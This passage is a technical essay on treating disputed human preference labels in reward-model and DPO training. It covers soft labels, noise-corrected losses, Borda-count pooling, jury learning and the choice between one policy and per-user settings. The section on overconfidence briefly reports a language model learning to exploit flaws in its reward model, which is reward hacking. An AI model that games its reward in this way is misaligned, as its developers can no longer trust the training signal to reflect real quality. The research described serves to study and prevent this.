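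Studies of text classification are similarly mixed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels had more effect on which comments a model classified correctly than on its overall agreement with annotators. Its soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at ranking disputed comments above unanimous ones. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), on finding arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, had a more encouraging result. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit arguments, and a soft-label model found 70.6% of these, compared with 60.8% for a majority-label model. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

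### Small panels

A 3–2 vote for A is weak evidence that 60% of people prefer A. If people were evenly divided, five random raters would split 3–2, one way or the other, 62.5% of the time. If 80% preferred A, the raters would still split 3–2 in its favour about 20% of the time.

One remedy is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible share as equally likely before the vote. The estimate is then:

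p = (votes for A + 1) / (all votes + 2)

For the 3–2 vote, this gives 4/7, or 57%, and the target gap shrinks from 0.41 to log(4/3) = 0.29. For a 5–0 vote, it gives 6/7 and a gap of 1.79, whereas the raw share of 100% would put no limit on the gap. With 300 votes to 200, the prior hardly matters, and the gap is 0.40. The uniform prior is a convenient starting point, but a developer with thousands of votes could estimate a better one from how raters usually split.

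There is some evidence that raw vote shares make poor training targets when there are few votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on photographs that many people had labelled. When they kept only a few labels per photograph, training on one person's label at a time worked better than training on the share of people who chose each label, especially where the small sample was unrepresentative. With all the labels, the two methods did equally well. Drawing one label at random gives the same loss on average as using the share, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds. It may not carry over to preference labels, but the method is easy to try.

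### Corrections for random errors

If raters disagree because some of them make mistakes, the developer may want to correct the labels to match what the raters would have chosen with more care. Researchers have developed such corrections mainly for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response based on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. It otherwise uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as reward model training.

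In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) compare two corrections. Both assume that a fixed share ε of the labels were flipped at random and that the rest show the true preference. L is the loss on the label as recorded, and L′ is the loss if the label were reversed.

- Conservative DPO: (1 − ε) × L + ε × L′
- Robust DPO: [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε)

The conservative version gives every pair the same soft label, 1 − ε, however its raters voted. The robust version subtracts the reversed loss so that, on average, the developer trains on the correct labels without knowing which ones they are. Suppose the true preference is A and 20% of labels are flipped, so ε is 0.2. The weights are then 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 on the recorded label and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 on its reverse. Over many labels, the loss for A gets an average weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the loss for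 B gets −0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 1.33 = 0.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as clean labels would require, where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

The researchers tested robust DPO by training a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the source of true preferences. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO scored 0.99 out of 1, as good as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they used a separate reward model, the conservative correction did help, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94. On Anthropic's public dialogue data, robust DPO improved a Llama model's win rate by 51%, compared with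 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

The film-review test suits the method because the researchers made the errors random and removed pairs whose true scores were close. Disputed preference labels may not be random, and they may not be errors.

### When the dissenters meant it

Applying the two corrections to all five votes shows what can go wrong. If a share p of raters chose A, the robust loss sets the model's target probability at (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). The conservative loss sets it at p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. For the 3–2 vote, the target gaps are:

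| Assumed flip rate | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 0.08 | No limit |

At an assumed flip rate of 40%, robust DPO treats the two votes for the long message as labeling errors in a population that unanimously prefers the short one. If those two raters really do prefer long messages, the correction discards their preference.

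The robust correction is right if ε measures only carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges some pairs carefully and decides the rest by a coin flip. Suppose raters are careless on 20% of pairs, and 60% of careful judgments favour A. Half of the coin flips match what the rater would have said after careful judgment, so the flip rate ε is 10%. A receives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58% of the labels. The robust formula gives (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 60%, which removes the effect of carelessness and preserves the disagreement among careful judgments.

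A developer therefore can't take the noise rate ε directly from the disagreement rate. Liu and colleagues mention reports of noise above 20% in many datasets, but such a figure is safe to use only if it excludes raters who disagreed because they wanted something else. They propose checking whether each rater's own answers are consistent instead, although people who find two messages equally good will also fail that check.

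Errors can also follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips labels according to length to create a false preference for short responses. When 20% or more of the labels are flipped, Dr.DPO, a noise-correcting method, does worse than ordinary DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single flip rate with one that depends on the content of the pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates errors that are more common on close pairs, which it describes as more realistic than uniform errors.

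Flipped labels are also hardest to correct on close pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that detects nearly all flips on clear-cut pairs, but states that no method can undo flips on close ones. When two responses are almost equally good, a reversed label looks just like an honest one.

The same difficulty appears in *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates the probability that each label is wrong. After researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the estimate averaged 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for the rest, so the method partly works. On 8,000 unaltered pairs, it tended to flag those where an independent reward model disagreed with the label. Some of those labels may be mistakes, but others may record a preference that neither model captures, and correcting them would remove it. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that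 more data would probably not solve the problem, because people differ and change their minds however many of them a developer asks.

### What the experiments measured

The choice of test labels can affect which method of handling disagreement looks best. A test that uses majority labels favours methods trained on majority labels, since it counts agreement with the dissenters as an error. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a classifier of toxic comments whose AUROC was 0.95 against aggregated labels but fell to 0.73 when researchers properly accounted for annotators outside the majority.

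Fang and colleagues compared treatments on four datasets with several raters per pair. In three of them the raters were people. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, they were ten reward models. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped pairs that split evenly. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was as follows for a Llama model with one billion parameters:

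| Training data | Majority label | Soft label | Spread | Spread with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5% | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 68.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |

Soft labels did better than majority labels on two datasets and worse on two. On MultiPref, majority labels did better with a three-billion-parameter model (75.9% to 71.7%), but soft labels did better with an eight-billion-parameter one (72.6% to 69.0%), so a single result could be used to support either method.

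Modelling the spread did not help by itself, but it did help when combined with anchors. The anchors came from Skywork, which scores 93.1% on RewardBench without any of this training, so the small models may have improved mainly because they learned from a much better judge.

RewardBench accuracy measures how often a model picks the right winner from a pair. The training raters' majority doesn't determine the right winner, but accuracy still gives a model no credit for predicting that people are split. Brier scores are more informative here. They average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the one-billion-parameter models trained on majority labels scored 0.29, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.31 on the four datasets, in the order of the table. Those trained on soft labels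 scored 0.25, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.26. On three datasets, majority labels made the models so overconfident that always answering 50% would have scored better.

Overconfidence matters when a reward model is used to train another model. Fang and colleagues trained a language model using reward models built from MultiPref, then scored its outputs with a larger reward model. With majority labels or the plain spread model, quality soon fell because the language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The soft-label model did not lead to this rapid decline. This result is probably the best practical argument for soft labels, although it comes from one dataset, one small language model and an AI judge.

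A second experiment gave less weight to labels that conflicted with a mainstream model's scores. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. A "global" reward model first scored each pair of responses. If it agreed with the local rater, the pair kept a weight of 1. Otherwise, the larger the disagreement, the lower the weight. In the basic version, the weight fell to e^−1, or about 0.37, when the global model scored the rejected response one point higher than the chosen one, and to about 0.14 when the gap was two points. The full method also dropped pairs on which the global model agreed with the local label.

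| Method | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no local training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary training on local labels | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The figures are average accuracies for two starting models. Oh and colleagues scored the models on labels from other users in the same country, not on a worldwide majority. The largest gains over ordinary local training are about one point, and they come from different versions of the method.

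Oh and colleagues also looked at the pairs where local users disagreed with the global model. On these pairs, the OpenAssistant model matched the users 27.4% of the time with ordinary local training and 18.2% with weighting. This drop is intended, because they want to avoid models that learn a country's most extreme preferences. But the weights depend only on the size of the disagreement, so the method discounts a strongly held local value as heavily as a mistake.

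They also compared the models' scores with the spread of survey answers in four countries. This test comes closer to measuring what a soft label should preserve. Similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, but they chose the four countries because the method had already done well there.

Developers can also learn the weights from a small set of trusted labels, as Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) do in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They start with equal weights, train the reward model, calculate how changing each weight would alter its loss on the trusted set, adjust the weights and train again. With about 155,000 preferences from the public and a trusted set of 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, learning the weights reduced the loss on a further 6,796 pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing 50% every time would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had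 learned very little about these subjects.

The method also undid most of the damage when the researchers mixed in labels from suspected bots. Adding 110,000 AI-written labels to 45,000 human labels made the results worse without weights, but with weights the mixture did better than either source alone. Weights learned on a small model also improved models up to 14 times larger.

This is the most convincing of the three experiments, but its weights depend on the trusted set, not on disagreement among raters. Qualified raters or automatic checks had supplied the trusted labels, so many pairs had something close to a correct answer, and the test pairs came from the same sources as the trusted set. For condolence messages, a developer would first have to decide whose preferences to trust, and the weighting would then efficiently favour those preferences.

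### How pooling loses a strong objection

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a Bradley-Terry model learns from the pooled comparisons of people who want different things. If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the model ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

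Suppose ten people compare three condolence messages. Eight mildly like one that says the death was part of God's plan, and two find it deeply hurtful.

| Message | Value to each of the eight | Value to each of the two | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of God's plan | 3 | −20 | −1.6 | 0.80 |
| Plain sympathy | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Form letter | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The religious message has the worst average value but the highest Borda count, so a model trained on these comparisons would choose it. If the two had valued it at 0 instead of −20, they would have given the same answers, but the message would have had the best average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. Soft labels don't solve this, because an 80% label stays the same however strongly the other 20% object.

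A developer could weight labels by how strongly raters say they feel, but people use scales differently, and anyone who exaggerates would gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority, either. Suppose three raters rank a short message first, a long one second and a poem third, while two others rank the long one first, the poem second and the short one third. The short message beats each rival by three votes to two, so majority labels would put it on top. But its Borda count is 0.6, while the long message scores 0.7 because everyone prefers it to the poem, so a model trained on all the votes would choose the long message. If the poem weren't in the dataset, the short message would win. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the first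 three claimed to prefer the poem to the long message, the long message would fall to 0.4 and the short one would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when the hidden variation is random and similar for every response, a model trained on pooled labels ranks responses in the same order as their average value, so pooling does no harm. Ordinary labelling mistakes meet this condition fairly well, but deep offence at one particular message does not.

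Modelling the spread can protect a minority if the developer also scores responses cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. For a model that predicted a spread of scores, the rate was 32.1% when the researchers used its average. When they instead scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, and choosing to score cautiously is a value judgment by the developer.

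### Choosing whose votes count

Gordon and colleagues think developers should make such decisions openly. Their system, jury learning, predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women, with a set number from each of several ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their votes and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

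Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries with the same makeup as the dataset's annotators would have. This changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the aggregate rating. The test compared predictions with each juror's own ratings, so a model of the majority had no built-in advantage.

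That 14% of verdicts changed shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Jury learning also needs a record of who gave each label, which HelpSteer2's public release, for example, doesn't include. Demographic quotas are a rough way to choose a jury, though Gordon and colleagues model individuals, so two women on a jury can vote differently.

Training a separate model for each group is simpler, but each model has less data, and a group's majority can still outvote its minorities. In the seven-country experiment, local training raised average accuracy by 3.6 points for the weaker starting model but by only 0.3 points for the stronger one. Oh and colleagues warn that people within a country differ. Their data was also in English, even for Chile and Mexico.

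### One policy or several

Many disputes over style don't require choosing one preference for everyone. If 60% of users want short condolence messages and 40% want long ones, a single policy disappoints at least 40%, while a length setting could satisfy nearly everyone without making the rest worse off. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats labelling as a problem of collective choice, notes that disagreement can be legitimate and that soft labels can preserve it.

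Even with perfect soft labels, a developer who trains hard against a reward model can turn a narrow preference into near-uniform behaviour. In the standard formula, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), where a higher β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose two messages start out equally likely, and a 60% soft label has led the reward model to score one 0.41 higher than the other. The trained model then writes the preferred message 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

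The argument for a single policy is strongest when a response affects people other than the user. For example, someone who wants help tracking a former partner's phone may prefer a model that complies, and others in the same group may agree, but the former partner has no say in the choice. It is also easier to inspect a single policy and hold someone responsible for it. Oh and colleagues add that anyone who can fit a model to a community's preferences could use it to tailor persuasion or misinformation to a region.

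It seems best for the developer to set one policy on harm to others and factual accuracy, and for users to choose length, tone and format. Cases in between, such as whether a chatbot should offer religious comfort, are harder. The developer could have the chatbot ask the user in those cases, but current tests discourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges unduly penalise models for asking users to clarify an ambiguous request.

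### Matching the treatment to the cause

The treatment should depend on why the raters disagreed:

| Cause of the dispute | Treatment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Use every vote in a soft label, shrunk for small panels, and correct for a measured rate of carelessness | Proofs and tests with artificial random errors; unreliable when errors follow a pattern |
| Missing information | Add the context and ask raters again | Extra context slightly raised agreement; the benefit for training is an inference |
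| Unclear instructions | Rewrite them and collect new labels | Clearer guidelines reduced disagreement; the benefit for training is an inference |
| Two readings of the user's request | Use a soft label, or reward a clarifying question | Mostly argument |
| Values or tastes, where users can each have their own way | Let users choose, or model individuals and groups separately | Better predictions of individuals; small and uneven gains for countries |
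| Values, where one rule must apply to everyone | Have accountable people choose the rule, then collect labels that follow it | The Borda result shows that votes can miss strong objections; who should choose is a question of authority |

Discarding pairs makes sense mainly when the developer plans to relabel them or has good reason to think they are spam. Lowering the weight suits labels from a source the developer trusts less, such as suspected bots, and the learned-weighting experiment supports this use well. Lowering the weight is a poor way to represent a split between reliable raters, because it leaves the target gap without a limit.

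For most disputed pairs, nobody will have checked why the raters disagreed, so a shrunken soft label is a sensible default. In Fang and colleagues' tests, soft labels usually gave better probabilities than majority labels and held up better in further training, though they were no more accurate on average. The case for shrinking them is based on arithmetic, not on a direct test with preference labels. No method of handling disputes will help with pairs on which all the raters make the same mistake.

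A developer can improve on the default fairly cheaply by asking the original raters to judge a few hundred randomly chosen disputed pairs again. If many raters change their answers, the developer can estimate how often they are careless and use that estimate to correct the labels. If most raters give the same answers again, correcting their labels would be a mistake.
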